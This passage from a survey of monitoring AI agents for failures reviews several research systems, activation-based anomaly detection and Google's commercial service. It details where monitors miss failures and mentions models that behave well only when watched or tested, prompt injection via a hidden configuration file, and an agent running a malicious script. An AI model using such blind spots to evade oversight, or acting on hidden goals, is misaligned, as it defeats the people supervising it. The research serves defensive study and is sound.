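| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
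| 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 |

An odd sentence at step 3 raises the text total, but the next ordinary step brings it back to zero. The alarm sounds at step 7, two steps after the tool broke. If the agent had given up at step 6, the alarm would not have sounded.

### The headline figure and the real runs

Dubey collected 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks. The agents used two small Qwen models, a small Llama model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best models available when the paper appeared in August 2026. Dubey had planted most of the failures.

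According to the paper's abstract, the monitor caught 71% of failures in these runs with false alarms capped at 5%, and its AUROC was 0.872. But the same figures (0.707 and 0.872) appear later in the paper as the results of a simulation, in which Dubey generated the telemetry directly without running a language model. Dubey warns that no claim about real deployments rests on this simulation. The abstract's figures probably come from it anyway, and they are a poor guide to how the monitor would perform on real agents.

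Averaged over eight data sets, the echo state network had an AUROC of 0.802, slightly below the 0.807 of a simpler detector based on Mahalanobis distance. Results varied widely between data sets, and each detector did badly on some of them. Of 1,002 planted failures, the network caught 645 and the simpler detector caught 429. Both missed the same 300.

The network's lead over a detector with no memory was larger when the run continued for longer after the failure started. On a scale that ends at 1, the lead was 0.09 when at most three steps followed the start of the failure and 0.40 when at least nine did. One would expect this, because a CUSUM needs time to build up and the network uses earlier steps to judge later ones.

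Dubey also combined the two detectors, using labelled examples to set their weights. The combination averaged 0.826, but on seven of the eight data sets it did no better than the single detector that suited that data set. It is therefore mainly useful to an operator who does not know in advance how long the runs will be.

### Which failures the monitor misses

The type of failure matters at least as much as the length of the run. In the table, the pooled figures for behaviour and content combine both detectors. The other rows are about the prediction-error monitor or the behavioural monitors in general.

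| Failure | Caught by the monitors | What else helped |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% on four of five sets of real runs | |
| Failures that change the agent's behaviour, pooled | 74% | Extra features describing content (79%) |
| Corrupted content with normal behaviour, pooled | 27% | Extra features describing content (58%) |
| Answers that lose touch with the retrieved material | 0 of 5 | A check on the content |
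| Slow change of goal | Missed | A measure of the run's consistency with itself, weakly |
| Plausible but wrong value from a tool | Missed | Only an outside source of the right value |

The monitor misses a slow change of goal because each step differs only slightly from the one before. If the scores in the invented run had risen to 1.4 and stayed there, the total would never have risen above zero, because the allowance k is 1.5. Lowering k would catch more drift but also cause more false alarms. The network's forecasts may also adjust to the drift, as they could with the hot pump.

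The monitor misses wrong values for a different reason. If a tool returns an invoice for $430 instead of $340, a good agent will add it to the others and report the total, so its telemetry looks like that of any successful run. Dubey added nine features that describe the content of tool results, including one that flags search results with no words relevant to the task. These features raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%, or to 45% when they had to share the original false-alarm budget. Neither version can detect a wrong number that looks reasonable.

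The token-uncertainty channel contributed almost nothing. Removing it left the AUROC unchanged to three decimal places and changed the detection rate by 0.002, so the monitor loses little when a provider hides its model's probabilities. This result agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found for agents that operate a desktop computer.

A language-model judge misses different kinds of failure. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a labelled sample of runs, and it caught 55% of failures while wrongly flagging 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had changed its goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content.

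One could use the monitor to decide when to call the judge. In the simulation, this appeared to catch about 82% of the failures a judge would catch by reading every step, with 8% of the calls. But Dubey had assumed a judge that caught 90% of failures. With the measured error rates, the figure fell to 43%, though the monitor still reduced the number of calls.

### Failures that nobody planted

Planted failures may be easier to detect than natural ones, because the person who plants them decides what a failure looks like. Dubey therefore ran 30 tasks without planting failures, at a high temperature so that the agents' choices would vary more. Eleven runs failed. In seven, the agent stopped before finishing and reported no problem, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed unsupported information into its answer.

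The behavioural monitors had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42 on these runs, so the failures tended to look more normal than the successes. The monitors caught only one of the three invented counts. Part of the problem was that the baseline came from runs at a lower temperature, but even with a baseline from the same temperature, the monitors flagged 36% of healthy runs.

Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the monitor may have done poorly because an agent that stops early takes fewer steps, which gives its CUSUM fewer chances to reach a high value. A check for whether the agent had completed its task caught all seven early stops and raised no false alarms. Dubey later ran 55 more tasks under a plan fixed in advance, but only two contained possible inventions, fewer than the ten the plan required, so Dubey draws no conclusion from them.

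Early stops may be very common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports 596 failed attempts by an agent in simulated airline and retail customer service. The agent did something that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. In the rest it stopped, often with a polite message handing the customer to a human.

Such runs contain little strange behaviour for a detector to find. On the same customer service data, a detector of repeated cycles had an AUROC of 0.670, while counting the steps gave 0.716. How well length predicted failure depended on the task. Failed airline runs had longer transcripts than successful ones (AUROC 0.740), while failed retail runs had slightly shorter ones (0.456). A monitor that learned from airline runs to flag long transcripts would therefore do slightly worse than chance on retail runs. A language model used as a judge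 did no better. It labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and ranking the runs by the probability it gave to that verdict still produced an AUROC of only 0.433.

The paper also measures how far a run's text is from the text of successful runs. With the same agent, this distance had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local open model did. An agent's normal text depends partly on who it is talking to, so a change in the customers could make the baseline unreliable.

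### A new baseline for every deployment

Healthy runs vary widely even within one deployment. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) points out that the same request, model and system prompt can lead to different sequences of actions. A baseline has to cover this variety, but a broader baseline makes a bad run more likely to look normal.

The baseline was almost useless when the model changed. When Dubey fitted the monitor to runs by a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model on matching tasks, its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Refitting it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the failures were detectable and the old baseline had caused the low score. Applying a monitor fitted on the larger Qwen model to the smaller one also gave results near chance, but the cause is less clear because refitting raised the AUROC only to 0.556.

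The monitor was also tested, without retraining, on two datasets from other groups. It had an AUROC of 0.745 on AFTraj-2K and 0.779 on ATBench. But at the threshold Dubey had set, it caught only 4.8% of AFTraj-2K's failures, about as many as an alarm that went off at random in 5% of runs. The failed runs tended to score higher than the healthy ones, but almost all of them stayed below the threshold, which had been set for different agents. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on a particular threshold.

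Abbasi and colleagues found similar failures in detectors trained on labelled attacks. When they hid the names of an agent's tools from one detector to simulate new tools, its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. Detectors trained on a synthetic benchmark had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on recorded runs from another benchmark, although the same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on runs from the second benchmark. A released monitor that was trained on neither benchmark, and used a language model to judge whether each action served the user's request, reached 0.93.

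Every deployment therefore needs its own healthy runs, collected with the same model, tools and temperature. Dubey's monitor needs at least 15, but a threshold based on so few runs is rough. If the operator sets it at the highest of 15 healthy scores, the next healthy run has a one in 16 chance of exceeding it, or about 6%, which is over a 5% limit on false alarms. Someone also has to confirm that the 15 runs were healthy, which is difficult when the most common failures look like success.

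Adjusting only the threshold takes less work but is less effective. Abbasi and colleagues reset one detector's threshold using 200 unlabelled runs from an unfamiliar domain, which reduced its false-alarm rate from 50–72% to 22–31%.

A monitor could instead keep learning while the agent is in use. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that forecasts an AI system's interactions, measures the surprise, updates its model and estimates whether a change probably came from the data, the hardware or the model. In their worked example, an event with a probability of 0.04 has a surprise of 3.22, above the threshold of 2.50, though they note that this does not prove harm. The proposal has mathematical guarantees under stated assumptions, but the example is only an illustration and provides no evidence about real agents. A monitor that keeps learning can also absorb a slow change for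 the worse into its baseline, as a typing profile that updates itself can.

### Checks that need no baseline

On the same runs, Dubey got better results from checks that involve no prediction than from the monitor. One check recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required.

| Method | Failures caught, low temperature | Healthy runs flagged | Failures caught, high temperature | Healthy runs flagged |
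|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 | 40% | 6 of 38 |

The monitor flagged 17% of healthy runs at the low temperature, more than three times the 5% allowed. If 1% of runs failed, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

The comparison favours the checks somewhat, because Dubey wrote them after looking at failures in the low-temperature runs. To correct for this, Dubey tested the unchanged checks on 120 new runs. The checks caught 54% of failures using totals alone and 93% with the required calls added, and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. On the same tasks, the Llama model failed in 110 of 120 runs, and the checks caught every failure.

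Sixty-three healthy runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6%. The true rate is probably much lower, because unusual behaviour cannot cause a false alarm. A correct total passes the first check however strange the rest of the run was. A third check, which tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs.

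The checks work because they suit tasks like adding up invoices, where a program can recalculate the agent's total and somebody can list the calls the agent has to make. Few such checks exist for an agent that writes a market report. The checks would also pass an agent that reached the right total but sent the customer's data to a stranger along the way. The best argument for a novelty monitor is that it might detect the extra call, though Dubey's results do not show how often it would.

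Low false-alarm rates matter even more when an alarm triggers an action. Dubey rolled 55 failed runs back to an earlier point and let the agent continue from there. Retrying without advice fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%, and giving it the details of the error, often including the correct total, fixed 36%. Over all 120 runs, repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them. The monitor, by contrast, would have sent 11 correct runs back for another attempt.

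The monitor's own alarms were less useful for repair. In a small test with five types of planted failure, retrying fixed only one type, changes of goal, and did so in four of five runs. Retrying does not help when a tool is broken, because the agent calls the same tool again. The monitor still saved time by ending such runs early. Agents stuck in a loop stopped after 10 steps, compared with 30 without it.

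### Trajectory Guard

A monitor can also score how well it rebuilds a run. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained an autoencoder on 5,752 good sequences of agent steps. One part of the network compresses the sequence into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the steps from them. Another converts the user's task into a list of the same length, so that the network can measure the distance d between a task and a sequence. Training minimises

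max(0, d(task, its own steps) − d(task, another task's steps) + 1) + 0.5 · reconstruction error

The network learns from the first term which steps suit a task, and from the second how sensible sequences usually go. A sequence looks suspicious if it fits the task badly or if the network reconstructs it poorly.

On the validation data, reconstruction alone reached an F1 score of 0.75, matching steps to tasks reached 0.82, and the two together reached 0.92. Much of the performance therefore depends on what the user asked for, which a pure novelty score doesn't use. In Zhao and colleagues' study of short tool calls, removing a log-probability computed without the request had a similar benefit.

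For the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good sequences, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a phone-contract task.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as a judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o Mini as a judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Variational autoencoder on averaged steps | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
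| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The three simpler detectors average the embeddings of all the steps, which dilutes the effect of a single wrong step. The last two did worse than flagging everything, which would get an F1 score of 0.63 on this test.

Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per sequence on a graphics processor, at least 17 times faster than the judges. About 46% of the test sequences were anomalous, and Advani chose the threshold using similar GPT-5 anomalies. The published results imply about 50 false alarms per 1,000 good sequences, so if 1% of sequences were anomalous, about 15% of alarms would be correct.

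The inserted steps may also have made the task easier than it looks. In both published examples, the altered sequence is two steps longer than the original, and the paper does not report how well length alone would distinguish altered sequences from originals.

Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two collections of failures from other researchers. It caught 86% of 3,802 security failures and 92% of 184 failures in systems with several agents. Neither collection contained any good runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both, and we can't tell from these results how often Trajectory Guard flags good runs by mistake.

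Unlike Dubey's network, Trajectory Guard gets worse on longer runs. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, probably because it has to fit the whole sequence into 128 numbers, while a forecasting network has to predict only the next step. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues found in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) that reconstruction error can also help locate the fault in a failed run, though their method uses a model's internal representations.

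### TraceAegis

Forrest and colleagues judged programs by whether their system calls had occurred together before. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents and adds rules about when each sequence of tool calls makes sense. Its detector needs only the log of tool calls, so it works without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

The detector first arranges the tools into levels by the order in which normal runs call them. An agent that directs patients to hospital departments, for example, looks up their symptoms before it contacts a department, and it may contact two departments in either order. The detector then splits each run into short units. The run for a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress is split into one path to orthopaedics and another to psychiatry. Finally, a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit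 occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics.

A new run can fail in two ways. It may contain a unit that never occurred in the normal runs, such as contacting a department before looking up the symptoms. Or it may contain a familiar unit under the wrong conditions, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. An alarm therefore comes with a reason, unlike a large prediction error.

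Liu and colleagues built two test scenarios, a clinic and a purchasing department, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. They repeated the test with several language models. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming each test included 300 normal runs, which is consistent with the published accuracy.

| Language model | Clinic, recall | Clinic, false alarms | Purchasing, recall | Purchasing, false alarms |
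|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score on the clinic runs fell from 0.95 to 0.50 when the runs were not split into units, because the summaries then mixed the rules for several departments.

The learned rules improved every model's F1 score compared with asking the same model directly whether a run was abnormal. But the test had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, and the advantage can disappear when anomalies are rare. On the clinic runs, the rules raised GPT-OSS-120B's recall from 78% to 97%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 8%. If 1% of runs were abnormal, the rules would reduce the share of its alarms that were correct from 28% to 11%. For DeepSeek-V3, the rules improved both recall and the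 false-alarm rate.

Liu and colleagues also tried the detector at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's own testers attacked the agent. In one attack, they hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before running the code it was supposed to verify. They also replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection, and the agent ran the script. The detector flagged both changes. In all, it flagged 132 of the 140 disrupted sequences (94%).

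This is better evidence than the synthetic scenarios because the agent was in real use, but the testers designed the attacks to break the patterns the detector looks for. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the company's normal runs the detector flagged. A legitimate change to the workflow would also produce unfamiliar units, so the company would need new normal runs after each one.

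## Measuring distance from normal in a model's internal activity

Agent monitors such as Dubey's score what an agent writes and does, so they miss failures that look like ordinary work. A company that runs its own model can also monitor the model's internal activity. For every token a language model reads or writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. Nobody can read these numbers directly, but a program can check whether they are unusual.

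Researchers hope that a model's activations will differ from normal when it gives a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. For example, an AI customer service agent might transfer a customer to a human because the company's rules require it, or because it has lost track of the task. The message to the customer could be the same in both cases, even though the computation behind it differs.

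### The diamond and the cameras

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed looking for such differences. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model represents internally but leaves out of its output.

In Christiano's example, a diamond sits in a vault monitored by cameras, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants the diamond to stay in the vault, but the model predicts only the camera images, which would look the same if a thief replaced the diamond with a convincing fake.

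The proposal starts from trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers would then look for an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in those cases, perhaps that it represents a stable object reflecting light into the cameras. For each new case, they would test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If the thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the model still predicts the same picture, but the explanation no longer holds because the original object didn't stay in place. The test should flag this even if nobody had thought of fakes.

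An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs rather than unusual reasons for a prediction. Freshly painted vault walls would make an input unusual, but the diamond inside would still appear on camera for the normal reason. An ordinary-looking input could also lead to the same prediction for a new reason.

Christiano hoped the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves a hidden goal. Such a model might give honest answers in training and false ones later, using the same knowledge both times but for different reasons.

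The weak point is that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible. As an easier test, he suggested backdoors, where someone trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. The detector is given the triggered input and only has to detect that something different is happening.

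### Distance in place of an explanation

Researchers who build these detectors mostly skip the explanation and instead record activations on trusted cases, fit a baseline, and measure how far a new case's activations lie from it, often using the Mahalanobis distance.

Distance from normal differs from the prediction errors in most earlier examples because nothing forecasts the next activations. The monitor therefore does not check directly whether a step follows from the steps before it. Earlier steps still have some effect on the distance, because a language model computes its activations from all the text it has processed so far.

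Distance from the baseline also doesn't identify the reason for a model's behaviour. Activations may be far from the baseline because a customer wrote in Portuguese, and they may barely change when the model does something familiar for a new reason. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether distance is a good substitute for an explanation.

### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions, such as whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The models learned to answer correctly if the question mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentioned Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer.

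The researchers fitted each detector to Alice's easy questions and tested it on hard questions from both characters. A good detector had to flag the change of rule but not the change in difficulty.

With only two names, a detector could succeed by noticing that the prompt didn't contain "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted examples. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 with two names. With the larger set, its best detector fitted only to trusted data averaged 0.87. Those figures come from different methods, but Johnston and colleagues also tested the same detector on both versions. With the extra names, it did better on only one task and much worse on many.

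The table gives AUROCs for four of the ten tasks. "Average" is the average across the detectors tested, and "best" is the highest result from any of them.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

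The "best" columns overstate how well an operator could do, because choosing the best detector requires labelled anomalies, which an operator would not have. Llama's detectors failed on city populations and sentiment even though the model had learned to treat the two characters differently. They were also near or below chance on three other tasks, but there the model had not learned to do so, so there was little to detect.

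Alice's easy city questions unintentionally all had the answer "true", and the hard ones all had the answer "false". This may have made Llama's detectors work less well, although Mistral's still worked.

Questions to which Alice and Bob would give the same answer are the closest match to the diamond example. On these, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama, compared with 0.790 and 0.712 on questions where their answers would differ. The detector therefore did not depend on the answers being different, which is encouraging for Christiano's idea. But the model has to recognise which kind of name it has been given before it can choose a rule, so the detector may have detected the kind of name instead of the rule.

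Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other detectors that use activations. These detectors tend to fail on the same tasks, so combining them would add little. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### 660 customer service runs

A model that switches rules when it reads "Bob" is quite artificial. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* applies the same approach to agents that fail on their own. The airline and retail runs described earlier come from the paper's collection, SILENT-Bench. A small Llama agent made 660 attempts, most of which ended in a polite hand-off to a human. The 64 successful attempts form the baseline.

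The detector reads the activations of the model's final layer just before each step. It compares each activation h with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the steps of the successful runs:

z = √(average of ((h − μ) / σ)²)

With three activations instead of 4,096, deviations of 1, −2 and 2 standard deviations would give a z of √3, or about 1.7. A typical normal step has a z of about 1. The run's score is the highest z of any step.

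Apart from its scale, this is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. Ignoring them is sensible here because the covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 64 runs are too few to determine them all.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
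| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

The overall figure for text is lower than the figure for either domain, so it understates how well a text monitor would do in a single domain. Activations still did better than text in both domains. The retail figures are rough because only 18 of the 460 retail runs succeeded.

In a smaller batch of runs, detectors based on activations and on text caught partly different failures. When the agent invented an order number, #W0000000, the text of its tool request looked normal, but its activations were far from the baseline. When the agent gave up in its first step, its wording was distinctive, but the activation detector had only one step to measure.

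Activations were also less sensitive than text to failed runs in the baseline. When 30% of the supposedly successful runs were actually failures, the AUROC for activations stayed at about 0.84, while the AUROC for text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. This is probably because most steps in a failed run are normal, so including failed runs hardly changes the average over steps. Lower sensitivity is useful because an operator can rarely be sure that every run in the baseline succeeded.

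### What a count of steps already shows

Like other maxima, the highest z-score in a run tends to rise with the run's length, so it can appear to detect failure simply because failed runs are longer. Counting an agent's steps requires neither the model's activations nor a baseline, so the activation detector should be judged only on what it adds to simple rules like this.

To correct for length, the paper fits a line that predicts each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length. It then subtracts the predicted score from the actual score and ranks the runs by the difference. This correction lowered the AUROC for activations from 0.787 to 0.679, removing more than a third of the detector's advantage over chance.

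This correction can be too harsh, since a run may be long because something went wrong. It may also be too lenient, since the number of steps was a better predictor than transcript length, which had an AUROC of only 0.640. On the airline runs, activations beat the step count by only 0.014. Most of their advantage came from the retail runs, which included only 18 successes.

Results were also mixed on arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure is a wrong answer given without an error message. Activations did better than text in six of seven tests, but better than transcript length in only four. In one test with a Llama model, length had an AUROC of 0.76 and activations had 0.65.

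The paper also compared 62 successes with a separate set of 73 failures that had no outward sign, meaning that no tool had returned an error. The AUROC was 0.624 for activations (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72) and 0.582 for text. Looking inside the model would be most valuable for these failures, but the detector was only modestly better than chance at identifying them.

Simple rules are even more misleading when a monitor has to identify the step where a run went wrong. The table shows the share of failures for which each method identified the labelled step.

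| Runs | Always name the last step | Name the step with the highest z |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 8B, retail | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 67% | 31% |

The rule of always naming the last step does well because of how the benchmark assigns its labels. If the agent merely gave up, no single step made the goal unreachable, so the benchmark labels the point where it gave up, which is usually the end. On failures where replaying the run confirmed a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. The Yahoo series had a similar flaw, since their anomalies tended to come near the end.

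*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore recommends reporting only the gain over the best rule that ignores the content of a run. Some published methods show no gain by that standard. On the hand-made part of Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method in the original paper named the right step 8.6% of the time, while always naming the last step would have been right 12.1% of the time. Other methods still show a gain. On the automatically generated part, a later system was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step.

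### From a score to an alarm

Even a real gain in AUROC may not produce a usable alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied this problem using probes, small classifiers trained on labelled examples to predict something from activations. Probes are not novelty detectors, but both need a threshold to trigger an alarm. Companies already rely on probes, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring.

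One of Gao's tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results that an agent's tools return. The probe read the agent's activations just after such a result arrived and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attack. Gao ran each case up to ten times, because an agent might resist on one attempt and obey on another.

A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The main probe, which Gao had chosen in advance, caught two. With a limit of 10%, the main probe caught 20 but raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases.

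Repeated attempts explain part of the gap between the AUROC and the alarms, because false alarms build up over attempts as they do over steps. A 5% chance of a false alarm per attempt becomes about a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent attempts. Keeping false alarms to 5% of cases therefore requires a much higher threshold than single attempts would, and few attacks exceed it. The excess false alarms at the 10% limit probably occurred because the test cases differed from the cases used to set the threshold. Gao calculates that if the two sets were similar, this many false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

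Gao also works out how many normal cases a threshold needs. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest of m normal scores. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if all m scores happened to fall in the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the operator needs

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

or 59 independent normal cases. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same formula gives 299. Dubey's minimum of 15 healthy runs falls far short of either number. SILENT-Bench has 64 successful runs, but the agent attempted each task four times, so there are probably fewer than 59 independent ones. In another of Gao's tests, on a website's customer database, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 independent normal cases, and Gao's procedure correctly refused to set a threshold at all.

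Adding activations to a text monitor improved the alarms in two simpler tests. In the first, which involved recognising high-stakes requests, the share caught rose from 38% to 64% with a false-alarm limit of 5%. In the second, which involved predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, the share caught rose from 61% to 72%. Adding activations did not help on AgentDojo.

A monitor with unlimited computing power and the same text as the model could match or exceed these gains without using activations because, as Gao points out, a model's activations are a fixed function of what it has read. In practice, activations help because the model has already done much of the computation, so a small probe can use the result with little extra computation.

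### Translating activations into text

A high distance or probe score gives a reviewer little idea of what the model was doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that translates activations into text. The method trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits important information scores poorly. The method uses reconstruction error only for training, not to flag anomalies.

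Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported this finding. This is close to what Christiano wanted to detect, because a model may behave well during a test for a different reason than it does in normal use.

The descriptions need such checks because training does not directly reward truth. A description can be plausible and help rebuild the activation, yet still mislead a human reader. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training.

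In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Monitors that read only text may therefore catch less.

Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. When the team investigates incidents in which Claude misbehaved, it often needs to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Investigators cannot learn this from an activation's distance from normal, but they might learn it from a translation of the activation, if other evidence supports it.

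## Agent monitoring in commercial use and in AI companies

Most companies that use agents can't access the model's activations, so commercial monitors work from logs of what the agents wrote and did. It is expensive to have a strong language model read every session, but a monitor that reads only some of them may miss sessions in which an agent misbehaved. Google's monitor reads a selection of sessions, while OpenAI's covers nearly everything the company's internal coding agents do.

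### Google's layers

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service for businesses that run agents on Google's platform. The first layer uses lightweight statistical and machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions. A language model then classifies each flagged session as a threat or not and generates an explanation. Another layer inspects individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters. The documentation does not specify whether the first layer measures prediction errors, simple counts or something else.

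In September 2026 the service was still in private preview. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent does this without making an error or breaking an explicit rule.

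Whether a novelty score rises in this case depends on what it measures. Suppose the catalogue has 20,000 items, so the agent makes 200 calls, and normal sessions average 4 calls with a standard deviation of 3. The number of calls is then about 65 standard deviations above the mean. But each call is easy to predict from the previous one, because only the starting point changes, always by 100. A monitor that scores only the next event, as DeepLog does, could give most of the 200 calls low scores.

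A very high count also does not show that anyone is stealing data. The user may be an employee checking stock or a competitor copying the catalogue. The language model in the second layer can read the user's request, but the user asked for pages of 100 items and the agent delivered them. To judge the session, the model would need information on who the user is and how much of the catalogue that person is allowed to see.

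Google plans to let customers supply that kind of knowledge. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says customers will be able to describe anomalies in ordinary language, combine the descriptions with fixed rules and test the result on past traffic. A shop could, for example, limit each session to 1,000 items. The test would show how many alerts the rule produces, but it would show how many thefts the rule catches only if the past traffic contains some.

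### What layers do for the base rate

Google Cloud presents the layers as a way to balance coverage and cost. They also help with the base-rate problem, because bad sessions are more common among those that reach the language model than in overall traffic.

In the earlier example, a company has 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad, and the first layer catches 70% of the bad runs and flags 5% of the normal ones. Suppose a language model catches 90% of the bad runs it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the normal ones. These error rates are made up for illustration.

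| Design | Runs the language model reads | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical layer alone | 0 | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| Language model alone | 100,000 | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Both layers | 5,065 | 63 | 100 | 39% |
| Both layers, harder normal runs | 5,065 | 63 | 500 | 11% |

The third row is correct only if the language model is as accurate on flagged runs as on others. It is probably less accurate, because the first layer sends it the strangest normal runs, which are harder to judge. In the last row, the model wrongly flags 10% of these normal runs instead of 2%. Precision falls to 11%, which is still far better than either layer achieves alone.

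The first layer reduces recall because the 30 bad runs it misses never reach the language model, even if a reader would easily spot the problem. Google's list of threats includes endless loops and runaway use of computing power, which simple counts can reveal. It also includes agents that abandon their assigned role, which an agent could do in one step of a session that looks statistically ordinary.

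Neither Google Cloud's documentation nor Pogorelec's article gives a recall, precision or false-alarm rate for the service. Without these, a customer cannot tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. Results from research monitors give little reason to assume the service performs well. Even the language-model judge in Dubey's tests caught only 55% of failures, though it was an older model.

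The service may also detect a problem too late to prevent it. Its documentation describes "near real-time" analysis of logs, separate from the running agent, although PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* describes it as flagging unusual reasoning in real time. Separate analysis avoids slowing the agent down, but the agent may have finished copying the catalogue before anyone receives the alert.

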